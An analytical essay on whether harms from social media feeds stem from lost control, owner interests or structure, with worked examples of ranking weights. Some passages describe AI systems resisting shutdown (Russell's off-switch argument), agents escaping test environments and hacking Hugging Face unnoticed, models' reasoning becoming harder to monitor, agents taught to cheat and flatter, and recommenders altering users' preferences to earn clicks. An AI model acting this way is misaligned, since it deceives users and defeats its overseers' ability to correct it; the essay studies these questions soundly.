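# Are Algorithmic Platforms Out of Control, or Do They Serve Their Owners?

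## How a feed is ranked, and what it means to control one

An algorithmic platform is an online service on which software decides, for each person, what to show, what to charge or what to answer. Social networks such as Facebook, TikTok and X are familiar examples, but online shops, streaming services and chatbots raise similar questions. Critics blame these systems for addictive use, political distortion, fraud and other harms, but disagree about the cause. Some argue that the companies cannot predict, explain or correct what their systems do (the loss-of-control account). Others argue that the systems do what benefits their owners or other elites, and harm other people as a result (the owner-interest account). A third group attributes the harm to competition, network structure and user behaviour, whoever owns or designs the system (the structural account).

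Facebook's feed shows why the disagreement is hard to settle. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced a new way of ranking posts that would favour friends and family over businesses, brands and media. One of his reasons, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021), was research suggesting that content from brands did less for users' well-being. But after the change, content that provoked outrage and stoked division gained reach. In 2020 the company cut the weight of a reshare in its formula from 30 times that of a like to 1.5 times. Arvind Narayanan (2023), in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, takes the episode as a sign that engineers have "very little" control over a feed's effects, and suspects that the 2020 fix backfired too. He also grants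 that platforms hold back from fixing such problems partly because the fixes cost them money. Whether Facebook lost control of its feed or got what it wanted depends on which parts of a feed people set.

### From candidate posts to a sorted list

A recommender system is software that picks content for a person who has not typed a query. On most social platforms, it uses engagement ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that the user will click, like, comment, share or keep watching. Engagement is a stand-in for goals the company may care about, such as revenue, whether users come back next year, or even civic life. The software can't work out from those goals alone which post to show a particular person at a particular moment, but a like or a skipped video gives it immediate feedback on each post.

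Scoring every post for every user would take too long, so ranking starts with a quick, rough step called candidate generation, which cuts the pool to a manageable size, typically a few hundred posts. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), reported that X, formerly Twitter, published the working settings of its "For You" feed on 13 August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the feed's code, traces one request in which the system gathers a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. Some candidates come from accounts the user follows and the rest from the whole network.

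Next, a machine-learning model estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each candidate post. It bases these estimates on how similar users responded to similar posts, drawing mainly on records of past behaviour. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record covering more than half a million videos. Individual predictions are still poor. On most platforms a user engages with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The predictions are much better in aggregate, so a feed can misjudge most individuals most of the time and still shift what millions of people see.

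Staff then decide how much each action counts. Facebook's 2018 formula multiplied each predicted probability by a weight that staff had set by hand, added up the results and adjusted the total for how close the user was to the poster. X's formula combines about sixty predictions, including the chance that the viewer will mute, block or report. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and copying the link 20, while a report counts against the post with a weight of 234. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that this viewer will take the action. Reports are rare, so their predicted chance is usually small and would barely affect the total without a large weight. Some readers of the code wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

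After the sum, more hand-made rules adjust the score. On X, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a post from an account the user doesn't follow keeps 75%. The software then sorts the posts by score and rearranges some of them for variety and advertisements.

An example with illustrative numbers shows how much the weights matter. Post A is an angry political post with a predicted 0.10 chance of a like, 0.02 of a comment and 0.01 of a share. Post B is a holiday photograph with predicted chances of 0.30, 0.005 and 0.002.

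| Weights for like, comment, share | Score of post A | Score of post B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 15, 30 | 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.30 + 0.075 + 0.06 = 0.435 | A |
| 1, 5, 5 | 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.30 + 0.025 + 0.01 = 0.335 | B |
| 1, 15, 1.5 | 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.015 = 0.415 | 0.30 + 0.075 + 0.003 = 0.378 | A |

Every row uses the same predictions with different weights. The bottom row imitates Facebook's 2020 fix, which sharply cut the weight on shares but left the weight on comments high. The angry post still ranks first because its predicted comments alone are enough to put it there. Narayanan thinks something like this may have happened on the real feed, since divisive posts reliably draw comments, but he says that only further internal documents could confirm it.

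The order can also flip without anyone at the company changing the weights or anything else. Suppose the weights are 1, 5 and 5, which put the photograph first. If the writer of post A learns to end with a taunt, and this doubles the chance of a comment to 0.04, post A scores 0.35 and returns to first place.

### What staff set and what the model learns

Control over a feed is therefore split. The platform's staff choose which actions to predict, how much weight to give each, which adjustments to make afterwards and which version to launch. The model learns the probabilities from what users do, and users and authors respond in turn to what the feed rewards. Facebook's staff once controlled more of this directly. In 2010 they ranked posts with a formula called EdgeRank, in which they set by hand even how much a photograph counted relative to a line of text. Machine learning later took over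 such judgements, leaving staff fewer settings to adjust.

People still have some direct control over the ranking, whatever companies may imply. When X released new code in January 2026, its owner, Elon Musk, said that the algorithm had been "purely AI" driven since November, according to Social Media Today. Yet the notes that X published with the code describe the final score as a weighted combination of the model's predictions, and in the August release the weights are plain numbers in a configuration file, which a person can change in a minute.

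Changing a weight is easier than predicting its effect. Twitter's 2023 code release revealed that the company multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, explains that the resulting gain in reach could be smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold, because reach depends on how users react and how their reactions feed back into the ranking. He also simulated demotion, the practice of making a post less visible without deleting it. Cutting the chance that a user sees the post by 10% barely changed its reach, while cutting it by 20% reduced its reach tenfold. The exact figures belong to a toy network, but a feed is hard to control if a small adjustment does almost nothing and a slightly larger one does too much.

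It is even harder for outsiders to tell what a feed amplifies. Twitter could not release its trained models without exposing users' private data, so outsiders could not rerun the feed to check. It kept the weights outside the main code because staff adjusted them so often, and despite Musk's promises, it did not keep the code it released in 2023 up to date.

### How a new version ships

A system's operator, the company that runs it and sets its goals, usually settles such questions by experiment. In an A/B test, the operator gives a changed feed to a random subset of users, leaves a control group on the old one, and compares the two groups on measures such as how many people open the app each day. If the operator likes the results, it launches the change for everyone. Staff can therefore judge a new weight by its effects even when they can't predict them.

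What platforms learn from their tests depends on what they measure and for how long. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. It could see this only because it ran an unusually long test; for most decisions, even six months is too slow. Harms to a whole society are even harder to measure. If a feed damages an election, the damage also reaches the control group and people without accounts, so comparing the groups may show no effect. Narayanan calls measuring such harms impossible even in theory. That seems slightly too strong, since a platform could in principle compare whole regions instead of individuals, but the objection holds for the tests that platforms ordinarily run.

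People still have to decide what to do with a test's results. In early 2021 Facebook surveyed users and trained models to label posts as "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts with higher reach were more likely to be bad, and the company set about demoting them. The first model suppressed objectionable content, but people then opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker one. The test measured the fall in app openings, but somebody at the company judged that the fall was too large to accept.

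### Direct and social alignment

The weaker model was apparently a success for Facebook, but it is less clear whether it was one for everybody else. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish between direct and social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whether or not it harms anyone else. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are costs that fall on people who had no part in the decision that caused them.

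Two of their invented examples illustrate the distinction. Ted builds a program to screen job applications and wants it free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. The program still reproduces the bias because it picks up on names, addresses and schools, which correlate with race. This is a failure of direct alignment because the program does not do what Ted wanted. Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network. He learns that it sharply increases political polarisation but leaves it unchanged. His system does what he built it to do, but it harms society.

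Korinek and Balwit then retell Mark's story, but this time he is dismayed by the polarisation. They now class it as a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. The recommender and its effect on politics are the same in both versions, and only Mark's reaction differs. That makes it hard to diagnose a platform from the harm it does, and real companies are harder to classify than Mark. "He does not change course" could describe a man who doesn't care, or one who has tried and found no setting that helps. An operator is also made up of many people. Engineers may be dismayed while executives are content, and the owner, meaning whoever controls the operator, may have commercial or political aims that neither group shares.

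Social alignment is difficult because people within a society disagree. Korinek and Balwit ask a system only to respect those rankings of outcomes on which there is general agreement, and they accept that many outcomes will have no agreed ranking. A system can also be socially aligned without eliminating every externality. For example, a company that wins customers by improving its product harms its rivals, and most societies accept that. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) counts users, content producers, platforms and non-users among those with a stake in such systems. Most of them would probably agree that a feed should not spread fraud. They are less likely to agree on how much politics it should carry, so the charge of social misalignment is weaker on that question.

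A system can meet either standard without the other, which gives four combinations.

| | Socially aligned | Socially misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Directly aligned | Fewer notifications on Facebook: users engage more over the year and face fewer interruptions | Facebook's 2018 formula, if the goal was engagement: posts that drew comments and reshares spread, divisive ones included |
| Directly misaligned | Facebook's first "bad for the world" model: objectionable posts lost reach, but people opened the app less | YouTube before 2012: ranking by clicks filled the site with clickbait thumbnails, a poor result for viewers and for the company |

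The 2018 formula's place in the top right cell depends on the "if" there. If Zuckerberg's announcement described the real goal, the formula belongs at the bottom right with YouTube's clickbait, as a system that failed both its operator and the public. Its weights and the angry posts would be the same in either case.

### Where delegation can fail

Korinek and Balwit divide handing a task to software into three steps, and things can go wrong at each. The operator has to identify its goal, convey that goal to the system, and rely on the system to turn it into the right actions.

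YouTube's trouble with clickbait began when it misidentified its goal. It ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, but it needed people to stay and watch, so in 2012 it switched to expected watch time. The dismayed Mark made the same kind of mistake. He wanted engagement, but he also cared about other things he hadn't thought to mention.

An operator may know what it wants and still fail to convey it. In Korinek and Balwit's example, Tim tells his phone late one evening to "call Jon", meaning his brother. The phone wakes his boss instead, because his brother is in the contact list as "Jonathan". A human assistant would have guessed which one he meant. A feed's instructions convey even less, since they consist of numbers attached to clicks and comments. Facebook wanted users to be satisfied in the long run, but its model could not measure this, so staff added a preference for friends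 and family by hand and hoped that it would be an adequate substitute.

Ted's program failed at the last step, turning the goal into action, and Netflix has had a public dispute similar to his. Some Black users complained that Netflix showed them film thumbnails featuring minor Black characters, as if it had chosen the pictures by race. Netflix replied that it does not ask users their race. Narayanan points out that both sides could be right, because a model that personalises by viewing history can reconstruct something close to race without anyone intending it.

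Korinek and Balwit warn that the steps cannot be cleanly separated, and Facebook's 2018 formula is an example. Executives may have been wrong to think that users needed more interaction. Or they may have had the right aim, and staff expressed it badly by counting a reshare as much as 30 likes. Or perhaps the weights were reasonable when staff chose them, but publishers learned to write for them faster than anyone expected. Each of these problems would need a different fix inside the company. But it is also possible that the formula did what Facebook wanted, which was to increase activity. In that case its engineers have nothing to fix, and pressure to change the feed has to come from outside the company.

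## The competing accounts and the observations that would separate them

The three accounts disagree about what the people in charge of a platform can do. On the loss-of-control account, they want to remove the harm but don't know how. On the owner-interest account, they could remove it but gain from leaving it alone. On the structural account, replacing them would change little. Much of the writing on all three accounts is about machines in general or, since the summer of 2026, the chatbots and software agents of companies such as OpenAI, so some of the arguments need adapting before they apply to a feed.

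### Loss of control

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that machines can produce things nobody put into them, and that the common, comforting belief that they can't is dangerous. His main evidence came from programs that played draughts. The designers listed the features of a position to consider, such as the number of pieces and their mobility, but the programs calculated how much weight to give each one from records of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had programmed it.

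Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they build, but warned that they might do so too late. He imagined a bottle factory run by a program for maximum output. The machinery does what the owner told it to do, which is not what he wanted. By the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, he is bankrupt and has an enormous stock of bottles that nobody will buy.

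Wiener compared this kind of failure to ataxia. A patient with ataxia may have healthy muscles but falls over because he cannot feel what position his body is in, whereas a paralysed patient may know his position exactly but be unable to move. A company can likewise lose control because it lacks information or because it cannot act. Facebook could see from a test that people were opening the app less often, but it could not learn from any ordinary test whether the feed had damaged an election, so on that question its condition resembled ataxia. Wiener put much of the blame on speed, but this fits feeds less well. Software ranks posts faster than any person could, but the harms in dispute build up over months or years, which gives staff time to act if they have the information.

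In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) traced the idea that technology has escaped human control through almost two centuries of writing, from Thomas Carlyle to the physicist Werner Heisenberg. He found it strange that so many intelligent people believed it, and he treated the belief as a sign that people had begun to doubt three things they used to take for granted: that they understand what they have made, that they firmly control it, and that technology is neutral, so its benefit or harm depends on how people use it.

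Winner also saw that the idea could be a convenient excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, used runaway technology to partly excuse the crimes of the Nazi regime. Winner rejected the excuse, but thought it revealing that Speer's audience accepted it so willingly. He also quoted Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending, who objected that people could be captives "only of other men". Winner conceded that such criticisms made a great deal of sense. Melman's remark could also summarize the owner-interest account.

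Social media has become a standard example of lost control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that the usual way of building AI, giving a machine a fixed objective, will become untenable because objectives are so difficult to specify completely and correctly. A Quanta Magazine profile of his work used YouTube as its most alarming example. The company set its recommender to maximise viewing time, and users and researchers noticed that it suggested increasingly extreme videos. The magazine wrote that the engineers "probably didn't intend" this. In his book *Human Compatible*, Russell goes further and suggests that an algorithm can raise clicks by changing users to make them more predictable. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, quotes the passage, calls the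 claim bold and asks what supports it.

### What "out of control" can mean

Critics of platforms often cite evidence that operators cannot predict what their systems will do to support the much stronger claim that operators cannot control them. Most large feeds probably are unpredictable in this way, but their operators can still test a change on a few users and withdraw it if they don't like the results.

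The problem is more serious if the operator finds a harm but cannot correct it. Staff may have no setting that affects it, each fix may cause a new problem, or too many people may depend on the system as it is. Winner called the way societies get into this position "technological drift". The Society Pages explains that he meant people commit themselves to networks of technology gradually, without realising how hard it will be to get out. Publishers that have learned to write for a feed's formula are a small example.

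A platform can usually stop ranking posts and show them in the order they arrive. When a company calls a harm impossible to correct, it generally means that it cannot correct the harm without people using the service less. How much use it should be prepared to lose is a question about its interests as well as its abilities, and much of the disagreement between the loss-of-control and owner-interest accounts is about that question.

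The most alarming claim is that the system resists correction. Wiener compared this to slavery, in which a slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent and completely obedient, but the two do not go together. Russell argues more precisely that a machine certain of its objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Uncertainty about the objective removes that reason. In the magazine's example, a robot is deciding whether to book its user an expensive hotel room. It estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10. Suppose that every value in that range is equally likely, and that she will refuse the room whenever its value is negative. If the robot asks first, she accepts 60% of the time, with an average gain of 30, so the expected value rises from 10 to 18, and a robot trying to serve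 her does better by letting her overrule it.

A feed that scores posts by predicted engagement does not estimate whether staff are about to replace it, and it takes no action to stop them. Creators, advertisers and users may fight a change to the feed, but they are people defending their own interests. The software agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 are more serious candidates for systems that resist control. For feeds, the loss-of-control account has to rest on companies' failures to predict what the feeds will do and to correct them.

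### Owner interest

Shoshana Zuboff applied the owner-interest account to platforms in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). In her history, Google and then Facebook discovered that they could collect far more data about people's behaviour than they needed to run their services. They used the surplus to predict what people would do next, and sold advertisers access to those predictions. Predictions are worth more when they come true, so the companies also gained by nudging people towards the predicted behaviour. Zuboff insists that executives chose this business model and that digital technology did not require it. Russell also describes platforms gaining when their users become more predictable, but he attributes this to an algorithm that nobody told to make users predictable, rather than to the business model.

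In *Have we lost control over AI?* (2026), Alberto Garzón, a former Spanish government minister, argues that humanity is not about to lose control of AI, because a minority has always held that control and everyone else is at its mercy. He thinks stories about Frankenstein's monster distract people from the doctor. Citing the writer Richard Seymour, he argues that an AI system can act only through infrastructure, permissions and objectives that people designed and deployed. The same argument applies to feeds, because a company runs the servers, decides which data the ranking model may use and sets the weights.

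Seymour also argues, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does, and that any purpose in it belongs to the people who designed it. Researchers may find it useful to talk as if a model had goals, because this helps them predict its output. But they go wrong when they treat those goals as causes that could generate further goals, such as avoiding being switched off.

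If Seymour is right, no system resists its operator in the way Russell fears, but the operator may still be unable to predict or correct what the system does. Wiener's bottle factory has no goals of its own either, and it still bankrupts its owner. Garzón also claims that all of an AI's objectives are "programmed in advance", which is at most half true of a feed. Staff choose how much a comment counts, but the model learns from users which posts will draw comments. Garzón accepts that unforeseen behaviour can arise, but says that political responsibility still lies with whoever deployed the system without controls.

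The media theorist Nick Couldry, by contrast, accepts the technical fears, which he says "were not hype", in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026). He cites Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that the company was becoming less able to check on its models by reading their written reasoning. Yet Pachocki proposed only to pace the next stage of development, arguing that the company needed that stage to stay at the frontier. Couldry takes this as a symptom of a deeper problem, which is that companies develop very powerful computation almost entirely for profit, national competition and efficiency. He thinks this will inevitably bring the technology into conflict with human life.

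Garzón doubts that control has slipped, while Couldry thinks it is slipping because of the pursuit of profit. If Couldry is right, proof that an operator cannot control its system does not count against the owner-interest account, because owners may gain by building systems faster than they can learn to supervise them. This makes his version harder to refute. Testing it would require finding out whether companies with less to gain from moving fast lose control less often.

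### Whose interest?

An owner's politics can conflict with the company's commercial interest. A company that sells advertising gains when people spend longer on its feed. Its owner may also want the feed to favour a party or cause, and may value that more than the money the company loses if advertisers leave. An observer who looked only at profit would mistake this for a blunder. Evidence that a harm costs the company money therefore counts against a commercial motive but does not rule out a political one.

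Advertisers also benefit because they can buy users' attention, and politicians and publishers gain reach when they learn what the formula rewards. States may benefit too. Garzón warns that a country that lets an American firm run its electricity grid is also handing over a weapon that can be used against it. Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* asks whose objectives AI systems are supposed to follow, since the interests of the industry's leaders differ sharply from those of American workers and people in the developing world.

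The beneficiaries of a platform differ in how much influence they have over it. A government can use the law to pressure an operator without owning any shares. A small advertiser gains from compulsive scrolling but had no part in designing the feed, and might prefer its advertisements to appear beside calmer content. Evidence that a harm serves "elites" therefore doesn't show that they caused it or could stop it.

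### Structure: user behaviour and competition

A platform could cause harm even if its operator had ordinary motives and its software worked as designed. Kristina Lerman's *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) attributes a wide range of harms to a systematic mismatch, which she calls "functional, not intended", between what engineers optimise a system to do and the human goals it is meant to serve. Engineers optimise the system to predict what people will do, but what people do is an imperfect guide to what they want or value.

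In her account, people react to many posts quickly and automatically, and these reactions are more frequent and more regular than considered judgements. This makes them easier to predict, so a model trained on clicks and viewing time learns mostly about them. The model's predictions then determine what people see, which affects how they behave, and their behaviour becomes new training data. This feedback loop magnifies the bias towards automatic reactions, and small early differences can grow into large ones that nobody could have foreseen. Across millions of users, the loop produces effects such as polarisation and false beliefs about what other people think.

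Lerman gives eating disorders as one example. People tend to pay attention to high-status individuals and copy them, so a teenager may linger over pictures of idealised bodies, and the system then shows her more of them. She compares herself with them and feels worse about her own body, which is a known risk factor for eating disorders. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it. Lerman offers this as a mechanism and acknowledges that researchers still dispute how far social media causes poor mental health.

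She also borrows from both rival accounts. She says feedback loops make a system's long-term behaviour difficult to control, which is a loss-of-control claim. Because engineers chose to optimise for engagement, a defender of the owner-interest account can ask why their employers never told them to optimise for something better. Her structural claim is that any owner who ranked posts by observed behaviour would get similar results.

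Competition may explain why operators don't choose something better. *Why We Fear AI* compares corporate boardrooms to the enchanted brooms in Disney's film of the sorcerer's apprentice, which keep fetching water long after there is enough. In its account, boardrooms keep pursuing profit because markets and share prices leave no chief executive free to want anything else. Links' *The silent bomb* interprets the call by several AI companies in September 2026 for slower development as an admission that none of them can stop alone, because whoever slows down will lose to the others. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) blame political and economic systems that are generations old and were not designed to manage widespread computing.

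Winner had proposed a general version of this question. The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* quotes a passage in which he suggests asking "What governs?" instead of "Who governs?" and wonders whether some conditions prevail whatever the character of those in power.

The claim that no executive is free goes too far, since Facebook accepted a small loss of activity when it demoted posts it judged bad for the world, though it refused a larger one. An owner with enough votes to be safe from dismissal has even more freedom. Platforms without serious rivals can help show whether competition or user behaviour causes a harm. They should do less of it if competition is the cause, but just as much if the cause is how people react to posts and they still rank by engagement.

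### Arguments that prove less than they seem to

Garzón infers that a minority controls AI systems from the fact that people deploy them. His example is an engineer who activates a model capable of cyberattacks without any safeguard to limit the damage. The engineer is responsible for what follows, but partly because he gave up control. In the same way, a driver who parks on a hill without the handbrake on is to blame for whatever the car hits, though he can't stop it once it starts to roll.

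Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* argues that the AI agents that hacked the software repository Hugging Face in 2026 were pursuing goals people had assigned to them, so accountability rests with those people. It also reports that the agents' activity was discovered only after more than two months, and largely by accident. OpenAI may have been responsible throughout, but it had little control over activity it did not know about.

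Defenders of platforms make a different mistake when they argue that no one intended the harm. Even if a company intended none when it launched a system, it may have been able to stop the harm later. Mark, in Korinek and Balwit's example, never set out to polarise anyone, but he learned that his recommender did so and left it running. Parmy Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, similarly complains that OpenAI had spotted warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them. She thinks that describing the agents as a "civilization" distracted people from this human failure. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* borrows Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" to describe AI as something people can blame for their own decisions, as Speer had blamed technology for his.

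A company may gain from compulsive use without having planned it, though critics of platforms tend to treat the gain as proof of design. Seymour's suggestion that warnings of extinction work as advertising for AI has a similar weakness, because a company can profit from a warning that is true. Neither he nor Garzón doubts that the people who issue these warnings believe them. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips argues that the dangers are real, disagreeing with others on the left who dismiss the alarm as hype.

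The owner-interest account doesn't require a plan. Operators test many versions of a feed and launch the ones that score well on a chosen measure. If that measure is engagement, and angry posts raise engagement, the feed may become angrier after a few hundred tests even though nobody proposed an angrier feed. The owners' interests still shaped the feed if people at the company chose the measure and kept it after seeing the results.

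The company's goals may change too. Mars Hill Audio describes what Winner called "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they have. A company that can measure clicks but not satisfaction may gradually stop caring about satisfaction. The feed will then serve the company's goals, and an outsider who checks only whether it does will find nothing wrong.

### Six tests

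All three accounts can explain why a feed causes harm, so harm alone cannot distinguish between them. The table lists six other observations that could, and the main way each can mislead.

| Test | If the operator has lost control | If the harm serves the owner | If the cause is structural | How the test misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the operator know? | It learned late, or knew of the harm but not the cause | It knew and kept the feature | It knew, and so did its rivals | Companies that study harm leave more evidence than companies that don't |
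| Did correction work, and at what cost? | The harm persists or returns in a new form, even after costly attempts | The harm falls, but the operator weakens or reverses the fix to protect its gains | Users, authors or rivals undo much of the improvement | The attempt may be half-hearted, and the operator often chooses the measure |
| Does the harm track profit or the owner's politics? | It tracks neither closely | It tracks at least one of them | It may track profit at all competing firms, but not one owner's politics | Heavy use can raise profit and harm together |
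| Does the system hurt the operator? | Often | Seldom for long, unless the owner accepts the loss for political reasons | Sometimes, if rivals are caught in a race | A short-term loss may be an investment, or mere carelessness |
| Does output change with the owner? | It may change, but not reliably as the new owner wishes | It moves towards the new owner's interests | It stays much the same | Staff, users and rules may change at the same time |
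| Does the harm appear without an owner or an algorithm? | It should be much weaker without the algorithm | It should be much weaker without the owner | Yes | A harm can have several causes, each of which adds to it |

It matters exactly what the operator knew. Staff may know that a harm exists without knowing its cause, or know the cause without having a remedy. Olson's charge against OpenAI concerns warning signs, the least demanding kind of knowledge. Ignorance can also be genuine or deliberate. Wiener's factory owner didn't know that he was making too many bottles, but a company that suspects a harm may decide not to measure it, and its files will then show less evidence of harm than those of a more conscientious rival.

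The correction test is usually more informative because it examines what the operator does. If a company refuses a change that would halve the number of fraudulent advertisements and cost 0.1% of revenue, the refusal is hard to describe as a loss of control. If the change would cost 20% of revenue, the refusal fits the owner-interest account, but it also fits a company that would lose its investors to a rival if it made the change. The company's reaction to a rule that would bind all its competitors equally can help separate these explanations. A company trapped by competition should welcome the rule, while one that profits from the harm should oppose it. This evidence is still imperfect, since a large company may support a rule because smaller rivals can't afford to comply.

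If profit drives a harm, the harm should be greatest where attention earns the most money, and smaller on services funded by subscriptions. But heavy use could also produce this pattern, because people who use a service more see more advertisements and have more opportunity to come to harm. If the owner's politics are the cause, the owner's favoured causes should gain reach even when the company loses users or advertisers as a result.

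If a system harms its operator, that is good evidence that it was not doing what the operator wanted. Clickbait on YouTube hurt the company, but the company noticed and changed what it measured. The episode therefore supports the claim that operators fail to predict what their systems will do, but not the claim that they cannot correct them.

A change of owner is a limited test of whether owners control the feed, because the new owner usually has the same commercial interest as the old one. If the feed stays the same after a sale, the reason could be that structure determines it or that both owners wanted advertising revenue. The comparison works best when the two owners have different politics.

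Lerman describes an experiment called MusicLab as an example of a harm without a commercial owner. Participants evaluated songs by unknown artists, and the site ranked the songs by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. A few songs came to dominate, and a song's popularity varied widely between groups that had started under identical conditions. Quality, which the researchers measured in a separate control group, predicted success poorly. The site didn't personalise its lists, so personalisation could not have been the cause. But it did rank the songs, so the experiment shows what a very simple algorithm can do, not what would happen without one. An unfair music chart is also very different from polarisation or fraud. And even if a harm exists without an algorithm, a particular algorithm may make it much worse.

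### How much "they knew and did nothing" proves

The most damaging evidence against a platform is often a document showing that staff knew about a harm and the company did nothing. Bayes' rule can help to judge how far such a document should change a person's beliefs about two competing explanations. The likelihood of the evidence under the first explanation, divided by its likelihood under the second, gives a ratio, and multiplying the original odds by that ratio gives the new odds.

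Suppose there are only two kinds of company: unwilling ones, which leave the harm alone because they gain from it, and willing ones, which would remove it if they could. A reader who can't tell which kind a company is starts by assigning a 50% chance that it is unwilling. She then learns that the company knew about the harm and did nothing. The numbers below are invented.

| Was there a fix? | Chance that an unwilling company does nothing | Chance that a willing company does nothing | Ratio | Chance that this company is unwilling |
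|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 89% |
| No | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 55% |
| The reader thinks both equally likely | 0.85 | 0.425 | 2 | 67% |

If a fix was available, a willing company would nearly always have used it, so doing nothing is strong evidence of unwillingness and raises its probability from 50% to 89%. If there was no fix, a willing company would usually have done nothing either, apart from an occasional failed attempt, so the document raises the probability only from 50% to 55%.

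A reader who doesn't know whether a fix existed ends up at 67%. With these numbers, she should also raise her probability that no fix existed from 50% to about 65%, because inaction is more common when nothing can be done. She then needs evidence about the fix. An internal test in which some change reduced the harm would raise the 67% to 89%, and good evidence that no change could have worked would lower it to 55%.

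In real cases, whether a fix exists may depend on what the company wants, because a company that gains from a harm has little reason to look for one. Even a fairly willing company might hesitate if the only fix would drive away a fifth of its users. If its chance of doing nothing rises from 0.10 to 0.40, the ratio falls from 8 to 2, and the 89% falls to 67%. Competition adds a third kind of company, which would act if its rivals did but won't act alone. Its internal documents would look much like those of the unwilling company, with the same warnings and the same lack of action, so even a complete set might not distinguish the two.

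## Models and simulations: can an algorithm cause harm that nobody chose?

Researchers can use models to test whether an algorithm can cause harm that nobody chose, because they decide what the simulated company asks for and can see whether the program does something else as well. They have used several models to examine Russell's claim that a recommender can earn more clicks by changing people than by serving their existing tastes. Russell argued that people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so a system rewarded for clicks will push users towards extremes. He wrote as though this had already happened and had contributed to the resurgence of fascism.

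### Earning clicks by changing the user

Russell's claim assumes that what people see changes their tastes, that some tastes produce more clicks than others, and that the system's training rewards it for clicks that come after the tastes have changed.

Suppose a user with broad tastes clicks 30% of the broad items he sees and 20% of the narrow ones. Each narrow item has a 10% chance of turning him into a narrow user, who clicks 50% of narrow items and never changes back. A system that maximizes only the chance of the next click shows him broad items, because 30% is more than 20%. Over 50 items, it gets 15 clicks on average.

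A system that shows him only narrow items gets fewer clicks at first. The chance that he is still a broad user when he sees item *t* is 0.9^(t−1), so the chance that he clicks it is 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.9^(t−1). This starts at 20%, passes 30% at the fifth item and approaches 50%. Over 50 items the expected total is 25 − 0.3 × (1 − 0.9^50) / 0.1, or about 22 clicks.

| Items shown | Clicks from broad items only | Clicks from narrow items only, 10% chance of change | Clicks from narrow items only, 1% chance of change |
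|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 15.0 | 22.0 | 13.2 |
| 200 | 60.0 | 97.0 | 74.0 |

With a 1% chance of change, narrow items need about 90 showings to overtake broad ones. That is not many on TikTok, where Narayanan's figures imply that someone who watches for an hour a day sees more than 300 videos. A weak influence can therefore be worth exploiting if it lasts. If narrow users drift back at more than twice the rate at which broad users change, showing only narrow items never does better than showing broad ones, however long the user stays. In practice, a small gain may also be too hard to detect among the other reasons people click.

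The system that optimizes only for the next click can narrow people's tastes too, by accident. If it shows a narrow item one time in 20 to keep its estimates up to date, about 22% of users will have switched to preferring narrow items after being shown 50 items. Once its estimates reflect the switch, it will show those users little else.

The number of clicks does not measure whether the user is worse off, since he may have found a hobby. To call the change a harm, a critic needs a standard besides engagement, such as what the user would have come to like without the recommender.

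### Programs that learned to change their users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a program will take advantage of its influence over its own future data. In a simple test, the program chose in every round whether to cooperate. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in that round and raised it by a full point in the next. The researchers trained the program to maximise only its score in the current round, so it should never have cooperated, and with ordinary training it almost never did.

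They then trained many copies side by side and, at intervals, replaced the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best 20%. Copies that happened to cooperate tended to score higher, so they multiplied, and large populations often ended up cooperating. The reward was the same as before, but programs were now also selected by their results. This selection was not always necessary. Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates how much reward each action will bring, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs without it. The program tended to repeat its choices, so its estimate of the reward for cooperating now wrongly included the benefit of having cooperated in the last round.

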